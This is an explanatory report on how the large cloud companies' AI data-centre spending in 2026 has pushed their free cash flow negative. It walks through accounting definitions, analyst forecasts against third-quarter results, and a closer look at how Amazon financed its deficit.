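# How AI capital spending in 2026 is straining the free cash flow of the largest cloud companies

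## What free cash flow measures and how data centre spending reduces it

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate, minus what it spends on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. According to the Financial Times' *Big Tech’s $725bn AI spending spree*, investors watch it closely because it measures what remains to service debt or return to shareholders. For years the largest American technology companies had plenty of it, because revenue from a search engine or a social network could grow much faster than the need for new buildings.

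The companies that build and run data centres on the largest scale, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and the business-software company Oracle. At the start of 2026, the first four planned to spend about $650 billion that year on long-lived assets, mostly AI data centres. By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more cash on such assets than their operations brought in.

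Two quantities go into the measure. Operating cash flow is the cash that comes in from running the business during a period, after wages, suppliers, electricity, interest and taxes but before any spending on long-lived assets. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money spent on those assets: land, buildings, servers, chips. The formula is a subtraction:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − cash capital expenditure

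Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, takes both figures from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. All five companies use this basic formula but differ in the details.

### Why profit can rise while cash falls

Profit and cash part ways mainly because of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. Suppose a company pays $60 billion for servers with a six-year life. The whole $60 billion leaves its bank account at once, but its accountants take only $10 billion a year from profit. Suppose also that the servers bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. Leaving out tax and interest, the purchase has these effects, in billions of dollars:

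| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers, after running costs | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Payment for the servers | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Effect on free cash flow | −45 | 15 | 30 |
| Depreciation charge | −10 | −10 | −60 |
| Effect on profit | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The purchase adds $5 billion to profit in the first year but reduces free cash flow by $45 billion. Over six years, it has the same total effect on both.

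If a company bought one such batch every year, its annual depreciation would be $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $60 billion by the sixth, when it would match the cash spent that year. If each batch is bigger than the last, depreciation never catches up with spending. Depreciation also continues after the spending stops, so a building boom reduces profit later than it reduces cash.

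Amazon's capital spending is well ahead of its depreciation. In the year to June 2026, it paid $173.0 billion for property and equipment and recorded $75.2 billion in depreciation and similar charges (Amazon, 2026). One quarter later, Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months. Alphabet's capex also exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter, reaching 121% of it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

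Depreciation is the largest recurring difference between profit and operating cash flow, but there are others. Amazon's accounts for the year to June 2026 show the whole route from profit to free cash flow, in billions of dollars:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income | 135.3 |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | +75.2 |
| Add back pay in shares | +19.3 |
| Take out non-operating income | −79.8 |
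| Add back deferred taxes | +41.4 |
| Changes in working capital and other operating items | −30.0 |
| Operating cash flow | 161.4 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | −173.0 |
| Proceeds from property sales, and incentives | +4.0 |
| Free cash flow | −7.6 |

The non-operating income is mostly a paper gain. In the second quarter alone, Amazon booked $53.4 billion of other income before tax, primarily from its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. This gain brought in no cash, so the cash figure excludes it. Deferred taxes are taxes that Amazon has charged against profit but does not yet have to pay.

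Working capital is the money tied up in unpaid customer bills and inventory, minus what the company has yet to pay. Customers and other debtors owed Amazon more as the year went on, which reduced its cash flow by $21.4 billion. Amazon also owed its suppliers more, which temporarily kept $13.9 billion in its accounts.

Companies can also delay paying for equipment, which directly raises free cash flow until they pay. Cash capex excludes servers that have arrived but have not been paid for. Amazon's unpaid equipment bills grew by $29.3 billion over the year. Alphabet's rose from $10.6 billion to $29.1 billion in the year to the end of June, according to Alphabet (2026). Both companies will have to pay these bills, which will reduce their free cash flow in the quarters when they do.

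### How a company covers the difference

Negative free cash flow means that money has to come from somewhere other than the business. A second formula accounts for all of it:

Free cash flow − dividends and buybacks − acquisitions and investments in other companies + net borrowing and new shares sold = change in cash

A buyback is a company's purchase of its own shares, which, like a dividend, pays cash to shareholders. Net borrowing is new debt minus repayments. It makes sense to count government bonds and other securities that the company can sell quickly as "cash" here, because large companies keep much of their savings in that form. In the first half of 2026, Meta's marketable securities rose from $45.7 billion to $74.8 billion, which more than offset a fall in its cash and cash equivalents from $35.9 billion to $15.5 billion (Meta, 2026).

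Take an invented company with operating cash flow of 100, capex of 120 and dividends of 10. Its free cash flow is −20, and after the dividend it is short by 30. It makes no acquisitions. If it will not slow its building, it has three ways to respond:

| | Stop the dividend | Use reserves | Raise outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Dividends | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Borrowing or new shares | 0 | 0 | +30 |
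| Change in cash | −20 | −30 | 0 |

Eliminating the dividend covers only 10 of the shortfall of 30. The other 20 must come from savings or outside financing. Cutting payouts helps more at a company that had been buying back a lot of shares, because it has more to cut.

A company can cover negative free cash flow from its reserves for as long as they last. Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer* (2026) gives Amazon as an example of a company that can have negative free cash flow without being broke. In July, analysts expected Amazon to end the year with an outflow of more than $12 billion and still have over $100 billion in the bank. The outflow has since grown well past that forecast.

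If the company raises the 30 from lenders or new shareholders, its cash balance stays the same. If it borrows, it must pay interest and eventually repay the 30. If it sells new shares, it owes neither, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company.

Companies combine the three. They can also change the first line of the table by cutting jobs to raise operating cash flow or by building less.

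A company's cash balance alone is a poor guide to its free cash flow, because borrowing can raise the balance. In the year to June 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was −$7.6 billion. It paid no dividend and bought back no shares, but it spent $42.0 billion on acquisitions, stakes in other companies and similar items. It also raised $75.2 billion, net of repayments, almost all of it long-term debt. That left a surplus of $25.6 billion, most of which went into cash and most of the rest into securities.

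### Why the reported figures are not fully comparable

Accounting rules define operating cash flow but not free cash flow, and companies use "capex" to mean different things in their announcements.

Leases cause the most confusion. A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like buying the asset with borrowed money. Microsoft includes these leases in the capex it announces, although it pays little cash when a lease begins. The leases are substantial. In the quarter to September 2025, about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion of capex went to long-lived assets, including finance leases for large data centre sites (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). For the following quarter, Murugaboopathy and Dogra, in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, compare Microsoft's operating cash flow of $35.8 billion with capex of $37.5 billion, including leases. Subtracting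 that capex from operating cash flow gives −$1.7 billion, but this is not free cash flow in the sense used here, because Microsoft will pay for the leased part over many years.

When those payments come, the cash flow statement lists the principal under financing, alongside debt repayments, so the basic formula leaves it out. A company that leases a data centre this way can report higher free cash flow than one that buys the same building, and the difference never reverses. Meta corrects for this by also subtracting principal payments on finance leases, which came to $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Ordinary rent, by contrast, lowers operating cash flow when the company pays it.

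Amazon's definition, by contrast, raises free cash flow. It deducts proceeds from asset sales and incentives from purchases of property and equipment before subtracting those purchases from operating cash flow. This raised free cash flow for the year to June 2026 by $4.0 billion, from −$11.6 billion to −$7.6 billion. Without that deduction, and with Meta's treatment of finance leases, the figure would have been −$13.2 billion.

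Companies deduct share-based pay from profit as an expense, then add it back when calculating operating cash flow, because giving employees shares uses no cash. It dilutes existing shareholders unless the company buys back enough shares to offset it, which does use cash. In the first half of 2026, Meta's free cash flow was $13.2 billion and its share-based pay was $13.7 billion, so treating that pay like cash wages would reduce free cash flow to about −$0.5 billion. Meta also spent $8.7 billion in cash on taxes connected with employees' share awards, and withheld shares from the employees in return. This spending is also classified as financing, so free cash flow excludes it.

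The companies also report on different calendars. Microsoft's fiscal fourth quarter runs from April to June, so the $19.6 billion of free cash flow in The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) should be compared with the other companies' second quarters. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. Amazon's headline free cash flow figure covers the trailing twelve months, meaning the latest four quarters added together. This smooths out seasonal swings, which matter to a retailer that collects much of its cash around Christmas, but it also means that Amazon's −$42.4 billion is not directly comparable with Alphabet's −$9.1 billion, which covers a single quarter.

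None of these totals separates AI spending from other capex. Murugaboopathy and Dogra used all capex because the companies do not consistently disclose the AI portion, though executives say AI demand drives most of the spending on data centres and equipment. Poleg gives the same caution about a chart of the five companies' combined spending in *Hyperscaler capex as a share of operating cash flow*. Amazon's figure, for example, includes warehouses.

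Christian Leuz, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that many hyperscalers probably have less free cash flow than they report. He thinks companies' freedom to define the measure tends to make it look better, and pointed to their discretion over share-based pay and leased data centres. The figures for Amazon and Meta are consistent with the direction he describes, but he did not estimate the size of the difference. At Amazon, the netting and the finance leases together change the result by less than $6 billion, in a year when it spent $173 billion. Definitions matter most when a company's free cash flow is near zero, as Meta's was in mid-2026. They also matter more when a company has moved data centres into special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies whose debt may not appear in full on its own balance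 sheet.

### How the 2025 tax law raises operating cash flow

Taxes reduce operating cash flow, so postponing them raises it. In July 2025 the United States enacted the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which restored a full deduction for qualifying equipment in its first year of service. Companies may also deduct domestic research costs immediately.

The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%, so deducting the cost of the $60 billion of servers evenly over six years would save the company $2.1 billion of tax a year. Deducting it all immediately saves $12.6 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. Operating cash flow is therefore $10.5 billion higher in year one than with the even deduction and $2.1 billion lower in each of the next five years, while the total tax is the same. AppleInsider, reporting a Morgan Stanley note on Apple, likewise described the benefit as mostly a matter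 of timing that leaves accounting profit unchanged.

Amazon's US cash tax payments fell from $7.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Law’s Tax Breaks Help Amazon Slash Its US Tax Payments* (2026), and the company credited new tax deductions. Its US profit before tax rose by 44.5% in the same year, To Vima reported. Amazon's worldwide cash taxes also fell, from $11.8 billion in the year to June 2025 to $6.6 billion in the year to June 2026.

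That fall of about $5 billion compares with a $40 billion rise in Amazon's operating cash flow over the same period. The law probably contributed more than the $5 billion, since without it the tax bill would likely have grown along with profits. Amazon's $41.4 billion of deferred taxes can't be used to measure the law's contribution, because it also includes tax on the Anthropic gains, which is unrelated to servers.

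Estimates for the wider group are larger but less precise. Kawa reported for Sherwood News that Morgan Stanley expected the 2025 tax law to add more than $70 billion to one year's free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, counted $51 billion of federal tax breaks for 2025 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla and judged that much of it likely came from the new law. His total includes older tax breaks, so it overstates the effect of the 2025 changes.

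Faster tax deductions for equipment help longest when a company buys more equipment every year, because the deductions on new purchases more than replace those it has already used up. Once purchases level off, the yearly tax saving shrinks to nothing within a few years. If purchases fall, the company pays more tax than it would have under the slower schedule.

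## What analysts forecast for 2026 and what happened

When Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported their results in late January and early February 2026, investors learned how much they planned to spend that year. The four had spent $410 billion in 2025 and $245 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech’s ‘breathtaking’ $660bn spending spree reignites AI bubble fears* (2026). Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, $50 billion more than analysts had expected. Banks and journalists compared the companies' plans with the cash they expected them to generate. They correctly predicted a steep fall in free cash flow, but most underestimated how steep it would be.

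### Why the February totals differed

Reports that month gave totals between $630 billion and $700 billion for what looked like the same plans. Alphabet and Meta had announced ranges, and Microsoft had given no figure for the calendar year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, estimated Microsoft's spending at $140 billion or more. Taking $140 billion, the plans add up as follows, in billions of dollars:

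| | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 175 | 180 | 185 |
| Meta | 115 | 125 | 135 |
| Microsoft (estimate) | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Total | 630 | 645 | 660 |

*After the big AI investments* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) reported JPMorgan's total as $645 billion, the midpoint of the range. The Financial Times' $660 billion matches the high end, and the $630 billion that Fortune (2026) used matches the low end. Bloomberg's "about $650 billion", in an article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, is probably the midpoint rounded up.

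Mixing fiscal and calendar years can cause a larger error. Bloomberg also reported that analysts expected Microsoft to spend almost $105 billion on capex in its fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. Adding that figure to the other companies' calendar-year plans would understate the total by $35 billion.

Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* (2026) reached $700 billion by including Oracle. TechCentral.ie's *AI investments of nearly $700bn squeeze cash flow at tech giants* (2026) gave nearly $700 billion for the four companies without Oracle, a total that is hard to reach from their announced plans. An unsigned summary, *AI Investment Surge Drives Up Capex and Pressures Tech Giants’ Cash Flow*, has the $660 billion total but lists Oracle in place of Microsoft. That list can't be right, because the high ends of the ranges for Amazon, Alphabet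 and Meta add up to $520 billion. Oracle would have to spend the remaining $140 billion in one year, and its operations generated only about $20 billion in 2025.

### What analysts expected the plans to do to free cash flow

Bradshaw (2026) wrote in the Financial Times article *Alphabet, Amazon, Meta Shock Investors with AI Spending Plans* that Big Tech companies would have to raise tens of billions of dollars during the year because their spending was outrunning their cash flows. Executives could cut returns to shareholders, draw on reserves or turn to the equity and bond markets. Edwards (2026) reported that the bank Evercore called the risk of negative cash flow a "red flag" for share valuations.

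Analysts forecast free cash flow for 2026 by subtracting each company's announced capex from its expected operating cash flow. The forecasts were worst for Amazon. Wallstreetcn reported that S&P Global analysts expected Amazon's operations to generate about $178 billion in 2026, $22 billion less than its planned capex. Morgan Stanley estimated Amazon's free cash flow at about −$17 billion, and Bank of America estimated it at about −$28 billion.

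These estimates are closer than they look. If both banks assumed capex of $200 billion, Morgan Stanley expected operating cash flow of $183 billion and Bank of America $172 billion, a difference of about 6%. When free cash flow is near zero, a modest error in forecasting operating cash flow or capex changes it by a large percentage. The February estimates were therefore better evidence that Amazon would have a deficit than of how big it would be.

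According to *Mag 7 AI Arms Race* (Singhi, 2026), the bank Barclays expected free cash flow to fall by nearly 90% at Meta and by 28% at Microsoft, with Microsoft's recovering in 2027. Meta generated about $115 billion from operations in 2025 and had about $72 billion in capital spending, so a 90% fall would leave it with roughly $4 billion in free cash flow.

*Alphabet Capex Surge and FCF Impact* (2026) reports a forecast of a similar fall at Alphabet, of about 90%, but does not name the forecaster, so the forecast deserves less weight than the Barclays estimate for Meta. Such a fall would have reduced Alphabet's free cash flow from about $74 billion in 2025 to about $7 billion.

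Wallstreetcn also considered whether the companies might cut buybacks or dividends. Meta had spent $26 billion on buybacks in 2025 and would probably have to cut them. Alphabet and Meta could still afford their dividends, which cost about $10 billion and $5 billion a year. Amazon had no payouts to cut because it had not bought back shares since 2022 and had never paid a dividend. Microsoft looked safest because analysts predicted about $66 billion of free cash flow for its fiscal year, though it also paid the largest dividend, which had cost $24 billion the year before.

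### How the spending plans grew

The companies raised their plans several times during the year. Fitzgerald compiled the guidance for 2026 at three dates, in billions of dollars:

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

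The four companies' combined spending plans grew by about $85 billion between January and October, measured by the midpoints of their ranges. Microsoft accounts for $30 billion of that, Amazon and Alphabet for $20 billion each, and Meta for $15 billion. Microsoft's starting figure is an estimate, so its share is the least certain.

Most of the increase came by May, when the plans added up to $725 billion, $65 billion more than the Financial Times' February total. The high end peaked at $745 billion in July and fell to $740 billion in October, when Microsoft lowered its figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

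Some of the extra money bought no extra computing power. AI data centres had driven up the price of components such as memory chips, and Microsoft said in the spring that inflation would add $25 billion to its capex, the Financial Times reported. Meta also cited rising costs when it added $10 billion to its forecast. Fortune (2026) attributed Amazon's $20 billion increase in July to memory costs. If higher prices fully explain all three amounts, they account for $55 billion, about two-thirds of the rise in the four companies' plans since January.

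Analysts tended to follow company guidance rather than anticipate it. Just before Amazon raised its spending plan to $220 billion, their average forecast for the company was $206.1 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Totals for the sector were hard to compare. FactSet (2026) expected five companies, including Oracle, to spend more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026. The other four companies' own guidance was already higher than that, probably because Oracle's and Microsoft's fiscal years ended before much of the increase. The rating agency Moody's thought the sector's spending could reach $785 billion, according to Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech’s $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026).

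By May, analysts expected the four companies to have combined free cash flow of only about $4 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of $45 billion a quarter since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. For the full year, they expected the companies' lowest free cash flow since 2014, when the companies' revenue was about a seventh as large.

The May forecasts, which the Financial Times took from the data firm Visible Alpha, varied by company. Analysts expected Amazon to burn about $10 billion during the year, less than Morgan Stanley or Bank of America had predicted in February. They thought Meta would burn cash in the second half and Microsoft in at least one quarter, while Alphabet's free cash flow would stay positive for the full year.

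### Epoch AI's projection of when spending would overtake cash flow

Epoch AI extended past trends for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle combined, rather than asking analysts what each company would earn. It fitted constant growth rates to quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. Epoch AI found that if those trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

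The crossing date depends on the two growth rates and on how far apart the amounts are at the start. Call operating cash flow at the start O and capex C. After t years, they are equal when:

C × 1.70^t = O × 1.23^t

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(O ÷ C) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

The denominator is 0.324, which corresponds to the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rising by 38% a year. The starting values come from the first nine months of 2025. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five companies had $143.5 billion in free cash flow for that period and spent $115.7 billion, or 27.4% of operating cash flow, on dividends and buybacks. Operating cash flow was therefore about $422 billion, and capex was about $279 billion.

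O ÷ C is then 1.51, and its logarithm is 0.414. Dividing that by 0.324 gives 1.28 years. The starting period's midpoint is mid-May 2025, so the two lines cross in late August 2026, in the quarter Epoch AI projected. This shortcut leaves out Amazon's busy fourth quarter, so it may put the date slightly too early.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If capex grew by 60% a year instead of 70%, the same calculation would put the crossing in December. Epoch AI found that starting its operating cash flow trend at different dates moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and that adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by about a quarter. It described the projection as a simple extrapolation, which did not model how much new revenue the data centres would bring in.

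Operating cash flow and capex both grew faster than the trend. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generated $542.9 billion from operations, about 29% more than a year earlier, and spent $556.9 billion on capex, about twice as much as a year earlier. Capex exceeded operating cash flow by $14 billion, the first time it had done so in data going back to 2011.

The forecast timing was also right. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined deficit of about $26 billion in the third quarter, and Oracle was burning cash too. Since the five companies' combined deficit was only $14 billion over the first nine months, they must have had a surplus of at least $12 billion in the first half. They went from surplus to deficit in the third quarter or shortly before it.

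Epoch AI's projections for individual companies were less accurate. It projected that Alphabet would cross around the first quarter of 2027 and Meta around the third. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. It was negative again the next quarter, when Meta's also turned negative. Both companies were well ahead of the projected dates, though a single negative quarter does not prove that a trend has crossed, and Meta's deficit was small. Microsoft, which Epoch AI expected to cross only in 2028, has not yet done so.

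### The third-quarter results

The four companies reported the following amounts for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | Operating cash flow | Cash capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |
| Total | 175.5 | 201.6 | −26.1 |

*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese business report, lists the free cash flow figures together. Alphabet's management gave the same figure of −$9.1 billion on its earnings call, and Ehsan's figures for Microsoft also give $18.6 billion.

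Amazon's trailing twelve-month free cash flow fell from −$7.6 billion in June to −$42.4 billion in September. The September total replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so the newer quarter was $34.8 billion worse. The −$33.5 billion figure for that quarter is consistent with this change if Amazon had a surplus of about $1.3 billion a year earlier. The operating cash flow in the table is −$33.5 billion plus the $75.9 billion of capex that 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reported from Amazon's earnings call.

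Fitzgerald gives a higher capex figure for Amazon, $78.7 billion, because he counts finance leases. He also includes leases at Microsoft, and his total for the four companies is more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier.

The four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, thanks to stronger quarters before the summer, but this was down from $150.6 billion over the twelve months to June. By the same reasoning as for Amazon, the drop of $88.2 billion implies a combined surplus of about $62 billion in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a deficit of $26 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

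### How accurate the forecasts were

The year was not over when the companies reported these results, so the full-year forecasts can only get a provisional score:

| Forecast | Result by October |
|---|---|
| Four companies: surplus of about $4 billion in the third quarter (May) | Deficit of $26.1 billion |
| Five companies: capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter (Epoch AI) | Correct |
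| Amazon: deficit of $10 billion to $28 billion in 2026 (February and May) | Heading for about $40 billion |
| Meta: free cash flow down nearly 90% in 2026, to about $4 billion (February) | $11.1 billion after nine months, with the heaviest spending to come |
| Alphabet: positive for 2026 as a whole (May) | Negative in the second and third quarters |
| Microsoft: negative in at least one quarter (May) | Positive in the second and third quarters |

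The estimate for Amazon in the table assumes that its operating cash flow keeps growing at about the recent pace. Amazon (2026) reported trailing operating cash flow of $148.5 billion in March. The total rose by $12.9 billion in the second quarter and $6.9 billion in the third, reaching $168.3 billion. If the fourth-quarter increase falls between those two amounts, Amazon will finish the year with between $175 billion and $181 billion. S&P Global's analysts forecast $178 billion in February, which may prove almost exactly right. But Amazon now plans to spend $220 billion rather than $200 billion, which would make its deficit between $39 billion and $45 billion.

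Meta had $49 billion to $59 billion of planned capex left for the fourth quarter. To reach the $4 billion of full-year free cash flow that the Barclays forecast implied, it would need at least $42 billion of operating cash flow in that quarter, compared with $32.8 billion in the third. Barclays' forecast of a 90% fall in free cash flow may therefore have been too optimistic.

Alphabet had between $63 billion and $73 billion left to spend, far more than its operations generated in the third quarter. It would need an exceptional quarter to avoid a third deficit in a row. The May forecast of a positive year is therefore doubtful, and the February forecast of a 90% fall now looks less extreme.

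The February forecasters went wrong mainly because they took the companies' first spending plans as final. Weak sales do not explain the errors. Alphabet's second-quarter revenue was 2.2% higher than analysts expected (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Meta's revenue and adjusted earnings also beat expectations in the quarter when its free cash flow turned negative (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

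That explanation fits the May forecast for the third quarter less well. The forecast was off by about $30 billion, though analysts already knew of plans to spend $725 billion, and the high end of the October range was only $15 billion more. Amazon probably accounted for much of the error. Analysts had expected it to burn about $10 billion in cash over the whole year, and it burned more than three times that in one quarter. Its capex, including leases, rose 44% from the second quarter to the third.

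Working capital and one-off payments made the quarter worse. Alphabet was building up stocks of TPUs, the AI chips it designs and has begun to sell to other companies, and had to pay for them before customers paid it. It also paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion. The fine accounts for about a sixth of the analysts' error, and no forecast of data centre spending would have included it.

Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale in most large countries from the third quarter to the second. A retailer usually collects from shoppers at once and pays its suppliers weeks later, so the change probably brought cash into the second quarter and pushed some of the bills into the third. If so, timing explains part of Amazon's bad quarter.

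Microsoft did better than the May forecast. Its capex including leases was about $45 billion in the quarter, below the $50 billion it had planned, partly because outside capacity arrived late. Microsoft often leases such capacity, so the delay may have saved it little cash that quarter. It expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, so the analysts could still be right.

Bradshaw's three choices described well what the companies later did. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies cut their buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, while their dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion. Wallstreetcn had also correctly predicted that companies would cut buybacks before dividends. But the estimate that the companies would need to raise "tens of billions" was far too low. Alphabet alone raised about $41 billion from share sales and debt in the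 third quarter.

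## Amazon: capital spending above operating cash flow

Amazon had the largest third-quarter deficit of the four companies in the October results. Unlike the other three, it had no shareholder payouts to cut, and it borrowed instead. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that the deficit is a normal effect of fast growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. He expects the deficit to reverse once the new data centres have been running for a few years.

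### How the surplus became a deficit

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. The table shows trailing twelve-month totals from the company's releases, in billions of dollars. Capex is net of property sales and incentives, following Amazon's definition.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
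| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Operating cash flow rose in every period. Between December and September it grew by $28.8 billion, or about a fifth, while capex grew by $82.4 billion, or nearly two-thirds.

The twelve-month totals understate how fast Amazon was using up cash in 2026 because they include the fourth quarter of 2025, which had a surplus of about $16 billion. The first three quarters of 2026 had deficits of $17.2 billion, $7.7 billion and $33.5 billion, for a total of about $58 billion.

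Amazon's free cash outflow for the twelve months to September was $42.4 billion, and by coincidence its operating cash flow for the third quarter alone was also $42.4 billion. The two are easy to confuse, and mistaking $42.4 billion for the third quarter's free cash outflow overstates that outflow by about $9 billion.

### From $200 billion to $220 billion, and more in 2027

In February, Amazon said it planned to spend $200 billion, citing AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites. In July, it raised the plan to $220 billion because of higher memory costs, 72% more than the $128 billion it spent in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

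In October, Amazon kept its capex plan for the year at $220 billion. It had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, over a third less than it spent in the third. Spending could fall that much, because the third quarter may have been unusually high. Amazon's unpaid equipment bills grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year, and it may have paid many of them over the summer. If it instead spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its capex for the year will be about $248 billion, and its full-year deficit will be about $68 billion rather than the roughly $40 billion that the current plan implies.

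Amazon also expects capex to rise significantly in 2027, according to a report on its October earnings call. It gave no figure. If operating cash flow reaches $178 billion in 2026 and grows by 29% in 2027, the same rate as in the year to September, it would rise by about $52 billion. Capex could then reach about $272 billion, roughly 24% above the 2026 plan, without increasing the deficit.

### How Amazon paid for it

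Amazon had no dividend or buybacks to cut, so it had to look elsewhere for cash. Its share-based pay increased the number of shares in circulation by 1.2% in the year to June 2026.

Amazon said in a February 2026 filing with the US securities regulator that it might raise both debt and equity. By the end of June it had raised only debt. It took on $67.0 billion of long-term debt in the first half of the year, about four-fifths of it in the first quarter. The long-term debt on its balance sheet nearly doubled, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. A figure of about $63 billion for its bond sales up to late November must cover only part of its borrowing, because it is less than the $67.0 billion Amazon took on in the first half.

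Amazon raised $62.9 billion from financing in the first half, after repayments. It used $24.9 billion to cover its free cash flow deficit and $39.8 billion for acquisitions, stakes in other companies and similar items. These investments were therefore a bigger reason for the borrowing than data centres were. By October, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

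The borrowing kept Amazon's reserves of cash and marketable securities at $123.0 billion in June, the same as in December. Amazon built up cash in the first quarter, when it did most of its borrowing, and drew it down in the second. The third-quarter deficit equaled 27% of the June reserves, so four such quarters without new borrowing would use them up.

So far, the debt costs little compared with what Amazon earns. In the second quarter, its interest expense was $1.3 billion, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier, while its operating income was $27.5 billion. Amazon also earned $1.3 billion in interest, which nearly offset the expense. Equipment suppliers also provided credit by waiting for payment. Without the $20.6 billion rise in unpaid bills, the first-half deficit would have been $45.5 billion.

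Herrera reports that Amazon also laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026, and later cut about 1,000 jobs in its retail department and 250 in devices and services. The savings are small compared with the building programme. If each of those 30,000 jobs had cost $250,000 a year in cash, eliminating them would save $7.5 billion a year, about 8% of the increase in capex over the year to September. Severance pay also uses cash before the cuts save any. Amazon's total workforce still grew by 49,000 in the year to June, to almost 1.6 million.

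Amazon received $2.1 billion from property sales and incentives in the first half. Selling its stake in Anthropic could raise far more. Increases in the stake's value made up most of the $69.1 billion of other income Amazon recorded in the same six months. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, which should make the stake easier to sell. A sale would add to Amazon's cash without changing its free cash flow.

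### Jassy's payback argument

Jassy explained his reasoning in an April 2026 letter to shareholders. AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and servers 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. The buildings last 30 years or more, and the chips, servers and networking equipment last five or six. Jassy says the cumulative free cash flow from such an investment is "quite attractive" a couple of years after it enters service.

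Free cash flow is strained when capex grows much faster than revenue, because the company is paying for many new sites while only a few older ones are earning. Jassy expects free cash flow to recover when revenue grows faster than capex.

An invented site shows how this works. It costs $10 billion: $4 billion for land, power and the building in year 1, and $6 billion for chips, servers and networking equipment in year 2. It opens at the start of year 3 and brings in $3 billion a year after running costs, until the equipment wears out six years later. Leaving out tax and interest, its cash flows in billions of dollars are:

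| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash from customers, after running costs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Free cash flow | −4 | −6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total | −4 | −10 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The site earns back its cost after three years and four months in service. By the end of year 8, it has produced a surplus of $8 billion, and the building can take a new set of servers. To earn back its cost in two years of service, it would have to bring in $5 billion a year.

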